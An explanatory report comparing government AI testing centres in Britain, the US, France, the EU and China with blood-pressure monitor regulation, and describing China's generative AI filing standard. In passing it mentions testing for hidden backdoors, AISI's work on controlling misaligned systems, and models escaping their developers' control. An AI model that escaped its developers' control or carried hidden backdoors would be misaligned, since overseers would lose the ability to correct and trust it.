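# Government centres that register AI systems, test them and measure their risk, and the standards, medicines and aviation bodies they are modelled on

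## What does a government AI testing centre do, and which older institutes is it modelled on?

A government AI testing centre is a public body that examines advanced AI systems and reports what they can do. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISSI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until October 2026. Both centres mainly study frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable available.

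People who propose government AI testing centres usually have an older institution in mind, such as a national measurement laboratory, a medicines regulator or an aviation authority, but these do very different work. Someone who wants AI "tested, like medicines" may be asking for a laboratory report or for a power to ban systems, so it helps to distinguish between these tasks first.

### Five separate jobs

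Keeping a register means recording which products exist and who is responsible for them. Testing means putting a product through a structured trial and reporting the result. In AI this is usually called evaluation, and it covers what a system can do, what it tends to do and what someone can make it do. Estimating risk means working out from a test result how likely harm is and how bad it would be, which also requires facts about users, attackers and safeguards that the test did not cover. Writing standards means settling in advance how to run a test and what result is good enough. Deciding means using legal authority to allow a product onto the market or keep it off.

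None of these jobs can replace another. A product can be registered without being tested, and a laboratory can test a product well but have no say in whether it is sold.

Older systems mostly divide these jobs among different bodies, which all rely on a national metrology institute (metrology is the science of measurement). According to the National Physical Laboratory's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, each country has one such institute, which keeps the national measurement standards and links other measurements to the International System of Units at a stated level of confidence. Britain's is the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), founded in 1900. The American one is NIST, so the US centre for AI developed inside a measurement laboratory.

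Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), convene the committees that write requirements. Laboratories and certifiers carry out conformity assessment, which means checking that a product, process or organisation meets those requirements. Accreditation is the formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do this work. A regulator decides whether a product can be sold. Aviation also has an accident investigator. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes of aircraft certified by the Federal Aviation Administration, so neither agency has to judge its own certification decisions.

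### Who does what for a blood-pressure monitor

An automatic home blood pressure monitor goes through most of this process. Its pump inflates a cuff around the arm, a sensor measures the pressure in the cuff, and software converts small oscillations from the artery wall into a systolic (upper) and a diastolic (lower) figure. MHRA's *Blood pressure measurement devices* (2021), guidance from the British medicines and devices regulator, explains that each maker develops its own algorithm by studying a group of people. The sensor can therefore misread the cuff pressure, or the software can calculate the wrong blood pressure from a correct reading.

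To calibrate a pressure sensor, a technician compares it with a reference gauge of known accuracy, which was itself calibrated through a chain of earlier comparisons going back to the pressure standard at a national metrology institute. Metrology institutes also do related research. NIST's *Another kind of fitness tracker?* describes scientists and doctors building a model of a human arm to learn how pressure inside a blood vessel can be detected on the skin.

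ISO has a standard for each kind of fault. For the sensor, ISO 81060-1 allows an error of at most 3 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) anywhere on the scale. For the software, ISO 81060-2 requires a trial on people, in which the monitor's readings may differ from the reference by no more than 5 mmHg on average, with a standard deviation of no more than 8. The limit on standard deviation is fairly loose. If a monitor had no average error and its errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, about one reading in five would still be out by more than 10 mmHg. A committee judged that tolerable, a decision that laboratory measurements alone could not have settled. British law does not require makers to follow these standards. The MHRA notes that a maker may instead carry out a risk assessment showing an equivalent level of safety.

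The Chinese company Shenzhen HanHan Technology recently took six models of arm blood pressure monitor through the American version of this process. Innolitics' *Arm Blood Pressure Monitor* (2026) reproduces the company's file, which contains a clinical test on 85 adults under ISO 81060-2, bench tests of accuracy and electrical safety, and a line-by-line comparison with a monitor that another Shenzhen firm already sold. HanHan's cuff fits arms up to 36 cm around, compared with 32 cm for the older product, and the company argued that this difference raised no new safety questions.

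The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, made the decision. In a letter of 1 April 2026, about three months after receiving the file, the FDA (2026) found the monitor "substantially equivalent" to devices already lawfully on sale, which allowed HanHan to market it. The agency reached that finding by reviewing evidence from the maker. Accredited outside reviewers may also help review this type of product, which FDA's *Product Classification* places in class 2, the middle tier.

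Separately, HanHan has to register with the FDA every year and list its devices. The FDA warns consumers that an entry in the registration database "does not denote approval, clearance, or authorization", and that some sellers display official-looking registration certificates, which the agency never issues. Buyers do mistake registration for approval, so under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) a firm that uses its registration to suggest official approval is misbranding its product.

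After a device goes on sale, its maker must report adverse events to the FDA, which also cleared it. Clinics are supposed to maintain their own instruments, and the MHRA recommends checking them at least once a year, or twice for dial gauges, which lose accuracy when knocked or dropped. Nobody does these checks on monitors kept at home. In *Accuracy of blood-pressure monitors owned by patients with hypertension*, Hodgkinson, Lee and colleagues (2020) offered to test the monitors of patients at seven practices in the English West Midlands. Of the 331 devices they tested, 86% read within 3 mmHg of a calibrated reference at every pressure tried, and 76% passed both this test and a check of their cuffs. The faulty monitors mostly read too high.

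Epidemiologists use different data to assess the risk such errors pose to people. In *The urgency to regulate validation of automated blood pressure measuring devices*, a policy statement for the World Hypertension League, Sharman, Ordunez and colleagues (2022) point out that an error of only 5 mmHg can put millions of people in the wrong diagnostic group. Some then take drugs they do not need, and others go without drugs that would protect them from heart disease.

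These jobs are assigned, but the results are still poor. Sharman and colleagues estimate that 75–80% of the automated blood pressure monitors on sale worldwide lack evidence of adequate clinical validation, and they blame loopholes in regulation. *Disparities in Blood Pressure Measurement* cites a survey of 3,411 devices from 457 manufacturers, in which only 20% had either passed validation or been declared equivalent by their manufacturer to a device that had. Buyers have to check a list to find out whether a monitor has been validated.

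Putting a measurement institute in charge of approval does not solve this problem by itself. The International Organization of Legal Metrology has long offered governments test methods for approving the design of these monitors, in a recommendation it revised in 2002 (OIML, 2002). In Brazil, the metrology institute, INMETRO, reviews each manufacturer's clinical report before the monitor can go on sale. Its reviewers know measurement well, but the data come from the manufacturer, and *Country experiences on the path to exclusive use* criticises this lack of independence. Sharman and colleagues want compulsory testing before sale by investigators who do not work for the manufacturer.

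### Why frontier models raised the question

Hodgkinson's team could borrow a patient's monitor and connect it to a reference gauge, but outsiders cannot test an unreleased AI model in a comparable way. The developer has the model, its training records, internal test results and, later, logs of customer use, and it chooses how much of this to publish. In 2023, when frontier models were spreading quickly, the companies that sold them held nearly all the evidence about their dangers. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar complaint, arguing that high-stakes AI outputs must not be accepted on institutional faith in place of verifiable evidence.

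AI testers needed standards as well as independence. Regulators of blood-pressure monitors can use ISO 81060-2, which states the allowable error in mmHg. In 2023 no committee had written a similar standard for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and there was no agreed pass mark, so testers would have to develop their methods while testing the models.

Britain and the United States founded the first institutes in November 2023. Britain had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce that April with an initial £100 million, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at its AI Safety Summit. The United States founded an institute of the same name inside NIST. Japan followed in February 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, governments agreed to link such institutes in an international network, and Canada and South Korea founded theirs in November. France created an institute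 and India announced one in January 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States dropped "Safety" from its own in June. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is close to the vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement.

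### What the AI centres took on

Government AI centres have mostly taken on testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it stood in late November 2026, the American centre's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, for example in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

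Testing centres depend most on developers' voluntary cooperation before a model is released, when only the developer can give access to it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can download and examine it. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

A report from one of these centres is much more like a laboratory's work than a regulator's. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a software vulnerability and measures how often it can build a complete working attack from it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model's success rate with those of other models, with 95% confidence intervals. This rate is one input to a risk estimate, but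 most of the estimating remains to be done because the rate doesn't measure how many attacks people will go on to commit.

The centres' other main product is guidance. CAISI helps industry develop voluntary standards. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft advice about evaluating "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. CAISI also represents American interests abroad against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome, a duty with no parallel in the blood-pressure example.

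Metrology institutes would not naturally fill the remaining role. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) offers to help with test methods, reference data sets and statements of uncertainty for AI. It considers ongoing conformity assessment of AI algorithms probably outside a metrology institute's remit and better left to dedicated organisations or to regulators who know the field. A centre modelled on NIST or NPL would therefore measure AI systems, but another body would have to act on the results.

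Britain and the United States have built up independent testing of frontier models but given the testers no power to rule on them. A regulator does rule on blood-pressure monitors, but largely from the maker's own evidence, and independent tests are scarce. CAISI's official duties include no power to approve, delay or block a model's release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) describes the federal testing framework of August 2026 as voluntary, and the White House had still not published it in September. In Britain, AISI tests models before and after deployment, but OIML's *AI Regulation* reports that the existing regulators of sectors such as health and finance keep the authority to regulate AI. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and require changes.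 Providers that do not comply can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

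## Which countries have such centres, and how are they organised?

By December 2026 at least ten countries and the European Union had set up public bodies to test or measure AI. The United States put its centre inside its national measurement institute. Britain created a new research body, which now sits in the same office as the prime minister's staff. France linked existing laboratories, and the European Union gave the job to a regulator with technical staff. These choices affect how fast a centre can hire, who can put pressure on its staff, and whether it can examine a model before public release.

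### The United States: a unit inside a metrology institute

NIST, which belongs to the Department of Commerce, splits its AI work between CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory, an older division (NIST, 2026). In March 2026 CAISI had five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, helping companies deploy AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing can serve all five, but the first three have more to do with trade and international competition than with danger to the public.

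The centre's evaluations are unclassified, so it needs other agencies for anything involving weapons or intelligence. NIST expects it to develop evaluation methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies.

The centre exists by executive decision, so an administration can remake it quickly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming in 2025 at President Trump's direction, and NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay where it was. The latest name reflects the president's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence" and doesn't mean that the centre has begun testing a new kind of machine. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the State Department had ordered diplomats to use the phrase in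 emails, speeches and official titles but to leave legal language unchanged.

CAISI depends on the voluntary agreements and public downloads described earlier for access to models, but as part of NIST, a federal laboratory, it can also use some existing legal tools. NIST has signed a cooperative research and development agreement on the centre's behalf with OpenMined, a non-profit. The centre also has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to help evaluate AI at the point of purchase. This memorandum may be the more important of the two, because a company that can ignore a laboratory's request may find it harder to ignore a customer as large as the federal government.

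The US centre has a very small budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June briefing by NIST's budget and planning officials, puts it at $11.0 million, about 1.3% of the $843.9 million that Congress gave NIST's laboratories for 2026. The briefing also shows that the administration asked Congress for $28.0 million for the 2027 fiscal year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the budget as $10 million, about an eighth of what AISI receives.

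The same request would cut those laboratories' funding by about a seventh, to $729.2 million, while the AI centre would grow to two and a half times its size. The House of Representatives' version of the budget would cut the laboratories slightly further. The main argument for putting an AI centre inside NIST is that it can draw on the measurement scientists in these laboratories.

### Britain: a new body close to ministers

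Ministers created AISI as an advisory body, without an act of Parliament. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments needed to understand AI better to regulate it effectively, and tasked the institute with building up the evidence for this. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 2025 whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), replying for the government in *AI Security Institute*, referred to the existing regulators.

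AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department. According to a government fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services. A minister, Ruth Anderson, said more specifically that AISI would be part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. This new unit contains 10 Downing Street and the Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister directly. At the end of November, AISI's website still listed it under the abolished department.

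Britain's AI Security Institute describes itself as "a startup in the government". In mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to publicly owned computers worth more than £1.5 billion, and it was giving out more than £15 million in research grants. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute's testing and research and for developing technical standards.

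Anthropic and OpenAI both have agreements with AISI, which also gets what it calls privileged access to how companies develop their models. Like CAISSI, it cannot require companies to give this access, but it can offer them more in return because it has a large team that also works on safeguards and on ways of controlling misaligned systems. If AISI finds a weakness in a model's defences before release, the developer can fix it.

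According to Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, AISI has formal agreements with the American and Singaporean institutes, shares information with Britain's security partners, and coordinates the international network of such institutes.

### Why Britain has a second body

In January 2026 the British government chose NPL, the national metrology institute, to run a separate Centre for AI Measurement, with reported funding of £10.5 million. AISI mainly studies what the most capable models could do in the worst cases, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping their developers' control. NPL's centre is for the much larger number of organisations that want to use an AI product and need to know whether it works as its maker claims.

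The field is called AI assurance, which NPL defines as identifying and reducing risks before they affect businesses or the public. The centre is the main part of the government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund. Its purpose is openly commercial, as NPL wants to bring trustworthy assurance tools to market faster and give Britain an advantage in adopting AI.

NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for an event on 10 November 2026, sets out three areas of work:

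- developing the measurement science behind AI testing, including how to define what a test measures, how to state its uncertainty, and how to make results repeatable and comparable
- helping companies develop and try out assurance methods in real settings
- coordinating the many firms, researchers and standards committees that already work on assurance, and sharing knowledge among them

The first of these is traditional work for a metrology institute. One of the launch talks was to describe the move "from frameworks to protocols". Under a framework, a hospital might check that an AI system is accurate and fair. A protocol would specify which patients' data to use, how many cases, which errors to count and how to report the result, so that a second laboratory could repeat the test. James Adams, who was to give that talk, already does similar work, testing the facial recognition systems that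 police forces use and reporting how their performance varies between demographic groups.

Stacie Hoffmann, who used to run digital standards policy in the science department, heads the centre and holds two other jobs at NPL. Most of the outside speakers on the programme came from assurance firms, consultancies, trade bodies and research institutes, and none came from the companies that build frontier models. AISI sent a deputy director, Oliver Jones, to one panel.

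There are good reasons to keep the two apart. AISI handles companies' unreleased models and shares findings with security agencies, so it must keep some of its work secret. A measurement laboratory is most useful when it publishes its methods in full and other laboratories copy them. The launch suggested that the two also answer to different customers. The government's keynote speaker leads on AI adoption at the business and science department, whereas AISI now reports to the centre of government. The United States has a similar split between CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory, but both belong to NIST.

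The roles of NPL and AISI overlap on standards. NPL is a founding partner of the AI Standards Hub, which helps shape international AI standards. Part of AISI's new funding is for technical standards, and at the end of November the prime minister said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies. A developer could reasonably ask which body's method to follow. It would be sensible for AISI to work out what needs measuring in a frontier model and for NPL to make the measurement reliable, but neither body has committed to this in its published plans.

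### France and other countries that use existing laboratories

The French government set up INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, without creating a new legal body. Two offices steer it: the general secretariat for defence and national security, which works for the prime minister, and the business directorate of the economy ministry. INESIA has no laboratory of its own, and four existing organisations do the work: the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the metrology and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of data scientists who help French regulators examine digital platforms.

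The French network includes LNE, which is both a metrology institute and a certifier, and neither CAISSI nor AISI has an equivalent. In 2021, LNE began certifying the processes companies use to design and maintain AI systems. PEReN can examine platforms from outside, and ANSSI already deals with cyberattacks. INESIA itself has no regulatory powers. Its staff and most of its money belong to its members, so its size cannot be meaningfully compared with AISI's, and its access to models depends on what each member can arrange.

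Canada also divides the work among several bodies. Its institute sits in the federal industry department, but the research goes through CIFAR, a research charity, and the National Research Council, Canada's metrology institute. India uses what its government calls a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central office sets priorities and universities and other partners do the research. Singapore gave the title of AI Safety Institute to an existing university research centre. None of the three institutes can compel a frontier developer to submit a model for testing.

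| Country | Start | Where it sits | Money or legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry | Several ministries steer it jointly |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | The centre opened in 2022 with S$50 million |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal industry department | C$50 million over five years |
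| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the information technology ministry | Funded through the mission |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million |

Japan and South Korea attached their institutes to established technical agencies, which could immediately supply offices, contracts and engineers. South Korea has also written its institute into law, which is unusual.

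Australia, like Britain, now has a second body, but with a different purpose. The *Office of AI*, in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, dates from 15 July 2026. It will design and legislate a national AI standard, including mandatory energy and water requirements for large data centres. It coordinates policy across government and is not a laboratory. The Australian and British governments both moved part of their AI work into the prime minister's department within a single week.

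### The European Union: a regulator with its own technical staff

The EU AI Office belongs to the digital policy directorate of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission created it by a decision in January 2024, and the AI Act, passed later that year, made it responsible for supervising providers of general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce that demand with the fines described earlier.

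In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as engineers. Its initial funding was about €46.5 million. Its staffing and funding look similar to AISI's, but they cover a wider range of work. Separate units deal with compliance, safety, robotics, innovation and the use of AI for public benefit, and only some of the staff could evaluate a frontier model.

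The office makes up part of the difference with outside help. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts, worth about €9 million in total, to build risk models and evaluations for dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can formally alert the office when they think a model poses a risk across the Union. An alert can prompt the office to open its own evaluation.

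### China: several agencies and no single centre

China divides the work among more bodies than any Western country. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, and companies must file many public-facing AI services with it. It can act against a service but is not a measurement laboratory. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which polices product quality and competition, oversees the country's metrology system, including the National Institute of Metrology. Cities and districts have begun to open testing centres. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links universities and state-backed institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and largely serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes in international discussions.

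A centre that opened in western Beijing on 1 March illustrates the purpose of the local bodies. According to the Mentougou district government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026), its functions are testing the security of data and AI, assessing risk and developing standards. In Britain or the United States, at least two bodies would share these functions. The district also expects the centre to support a pilot zone for digital security and to help the local AI industry grow, using the computing power of a nearby technology park. Its role in helping the industry gives the centre an obvious reason to keep local companies happy.

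The market regulator has the most ambitious plan. In May 2026 it issued a guideline on AI metrology jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) lists its six areas:

- foundational support
- general technology
- core technology
- technical standards for metrology
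- the metrology service industry
- the use of AI to improve metrology itself

The guideline's headings are vague, but some of the tasks under them are specific. *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (Tang, 2026) describes a call for research into monitoring the internal states of AI systems, because the agencies see opaque algorithms as hard to measure. The agencies also call for standard reference datasets, which would serve roughly the same purpose as a reference gauge for a pressure sensor, and for measurement devices based on Chinese intellectual property. The guideline covers algorithms, the efficiency of computing power and the quality of data, and the agencies want the results used in 14 sectors, including manufacturing, healthcare and transport.

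The guideline supports national research and application centres for metrology technologies. The market regulator plans to build "a number of" these centres for AI, starting with pilot projects in priority areas such as healthcare and what it calls smart supervision. Neither account gives an exact number, a budget or a date for the centres.

The purpose is much closer to that of NPL's centre than to that of AISI. The market regulator presents the guideline as a shift from expanding computing power towards improving quality, and its examples include the reliability of an AI system that diagnoses illness. The reported tasks do not include measuring whether a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid. Some researchers in China work on such dangers, several of them in the safety association's member institutes, but the association has no regulatory authority. A worrying result from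 one of those institutes would have to reach the internet regulator or another ministry before anyone could act on it.

### What each design gains and loses

Metrology institutes know how to run fair comparisons. NIST had been publishing comparisons of face recognition software for two decades before it had an AI safety institute, and LNE and NPL have similar experience. At first, though, such institutes lack people who have trained a frontier model and know where to look for abilities that may not be obvious. AISI hired some of those people from the companies it tests. This has given it an unusually deep knowledge of the models, but it also means its staff have friends, and possibly future jobs, in the industry. A network such as INESIA has experts from the start, but they also have other work to do for their home institutions.

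Hiring depends as much on money as on how a centre is organised. AISI grew from nothing to more than 100 technical staff in under three years, helped by £66 million a year and probably by its start-up culture. If one technical employee at CAISI cost $300,000 a year with overheads, its entire $11.0 million budget would pay for about 36 people and leave nothing for computing. It would be unfair to blame NIST for a shortage that comes from the budget. Even OpenAI, whose models CAISI evaluates, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The AI Office has a different constraint, because the Commission's staff rules generally limit its posts to EU citizens, and many people with the right experience are American, British or Chinese.

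Independence is harder to judge. The American experience of 2026 counts against the idea that a scientific institute outside the political centre shields its staff best. NIST's director has run CAISSI since the centre's own director resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the centre has stopped publishing its findings on some models. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, reportedly because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A month later, according to ABC News, two former officials said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

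Critics quoted in that report fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think the centre would gain attention and perhaps money from being near the president. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and neither describes anyone changing a test result. But they do show that belonging to a respected laboratory gives a centre little protection when it has no law of its own and its budget is a tiny fraction of its parent's.

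Britain deliberately placed its institute close to the centre of government, and one clear benefit is that its findings reach the prime minister unusually quickly. On 30 November AISI published a letter to him from its directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) credits AISI with briefing him on the growing risks. Also on 30 November, he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and called for international agreement on four safeguards, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risk.

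The drawback is that AISI can look like part of the government's own staff. Until the end of September its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her change of role, but she still had two posts, one in the institute and one advising the government's AI Taskforce. The same person could therefore oversee a test and advise ministers on how to respond to the results. This saves time, but it makes it difficult for an outsider to distinguish the evidence from the policy.

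AISI has been less responsive to Parliament. In September the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to AISI's director that the committee had asked for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for an answer, and was then offered a date when its members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The government was reorganising that July, which may explain some of the delay. But because AISI has no statute, it owes Parliament only what ministers and convention require, and a committee chair's main way to press it is to write a letter of complaint.

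The AI Office has the strongest legal basis of the four. Ministers in one country cannot rename it, move it or tell it to stop supervising models, because its duties are set out in a regulation that only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can change. It also depends least on companies' goodwill. But it is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, and the Commission wants Europe to build and adopt more AI. Some of the office's units promote AI and others regulate it. A company that disputes a technical finding can therefore complain to commissioners who are also trying to persuade it to invest in Europe.

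## How are AI systems registered with a government?

Most of the centres described above learn about a model because its developer chooses to tell them. A register requires the company to enter its system in an official record under its own name, so the government at least knows that the system exists and who is responsible for it.

Some registers, like the FDA's list of medical devices, only record products. The maker fills in a form and no official examines the product, so the entry is not evidence of its quality. In other registers, an entry is in effect permission to sell, because officials list a product only after it passes a test. The wording of a law does not always show which kind of register it creates. China's rules, for example, describe a filing procedure, which someone who had read only the rules would probably mistake for paperwork.

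### One Chinese service, from form to filing number

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed China's national filing and another 955 applications had completed a lighter local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest two-monthly notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025.

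One of the services is Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's phones. It completed its filing on 8 July 2026, according to 快科技's technology news report *国行苹果智能过审！集成阿里千问提供AI能力支持* (2026). A week later the regulator published its entry and those of six other services that run on phones, in a notice that Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reproduces. Apple has not described its filing process, but lawyers who guide companies through filing have explained the usual steps.

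Apple had to file under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Services must file if they have "public opinion attributes" or a capacity for social mobilisation, which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot and image generator. The rules do not cover research or purely internal business tools.

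Such a company usually has to file twice. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a law-firm guide. The older procedure, the algorithm filing, dates from March 2022 and was designed for software that recommends videos and news. The provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication no later than ten working days after launch. The generative AI filing comes before launch and is much harder.

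The best description of this harder filing is in *sb 1047 with socialist characteristics*, for which the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The company submits a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial cyberspace office accounts for testing the unreleased model. Some of the lawyers said that officials had hired outside agencies to do this. If the officials dislike the model's answers, the company retrains it and the officials test it again, sometimes for several rounds.

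According to the Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the provincial office sends the file to the national regulator, which publishes the number of each successful filing. Lawyers disagreed about how much testing the provinces do and how much they leave to the national regulator. Practice may well differ between provinces and may have changed since 2024.

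Qian's *China's AI Landscape* found from more than 6,000 records in China's AI registers that a new model typically takes two to five months to register. Apple may have waited longer to register Apple Intelligence. Its Shanghai subsidiary received the registration number Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057, according to *苹果Apple智能完成备案*, a post by the Sina account 每日新闻摘录 (2026). The number appears to include a date, 16 June 2025. If Apple applied that day, the process took almost 13 months. The same post says that Apple Intelligence features appeared briefly on some Chinese devices in March 2026 and were hurriedly withdrawn.

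Once a service is running, its provider must show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. A company that only calls someone else's filed model through a programming interface (API) can register with its local office instead, and displays the number that office gives it.

Scholars disagree about whether this system is a register or a licence. Bit Wise contrasts two accounts. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observation that many firms now only register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators made the process more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Sheehan's description fits the evidence better, because officials use the model before the public does and the company cannot lawfully launch until they accept the filing.

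Unlike a normal licensing system, this one has no formal refusal. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. The regulator publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had completed filing. However, 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to release them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many companies gave up, or why.

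### What a Chinese service has to pass

The technical requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but its drafters wrote it to support filing and registration, so a company that ignores it is taking a considerable risk. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which all have their own models, helped draft it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

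The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. Eight are violations of what it calls the socialist core values, including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate content and unhelpful content, matter mainly for services with higher safety requirements, such as those giving medical or financial information.

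Checks begin with the training data. Before collecting data from a source such as a website or a supplier, the developer examines a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the developer may not collect from that source. The developer samples the data again after collecting it, and may not use it for training if the share is above 5%. These checks cover 29 of the 31 risks, leaving out inaccurate and unhelpful content.

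At least 90% of the finished model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. Appendix B of the standard sets out how an assessor can check this. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others, and updates it monthly. The developer also keeps two banks of at least 500 questions each to test refusals, one with questions the model should refuse and one with questions it should answer.

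| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Model outputs, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
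| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |

The bank of questions that a model should answer prevents developers from passing the content test by making the model refuse to discuss anything sensitive. It must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs, as well as about gender, age and health. In a sample of 300 of these questions, the model may refuse no more than 15.

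The pass marks apply to the whole sample, with no minimum for each risk, so a model can fail every question about one risk and still pass. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 about separatism. A random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them, and a model that failed all 25 but nothing else would score 97.5%. The model might also pass the refusal test. If 20 of that test's 500 questions are about separatism, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of them, and a model that wrongly answered only those 12 would still refuse 96%. Officials trying the model through their own accounts can be much stricter, and the lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed all expected politically sensitive content to come first.

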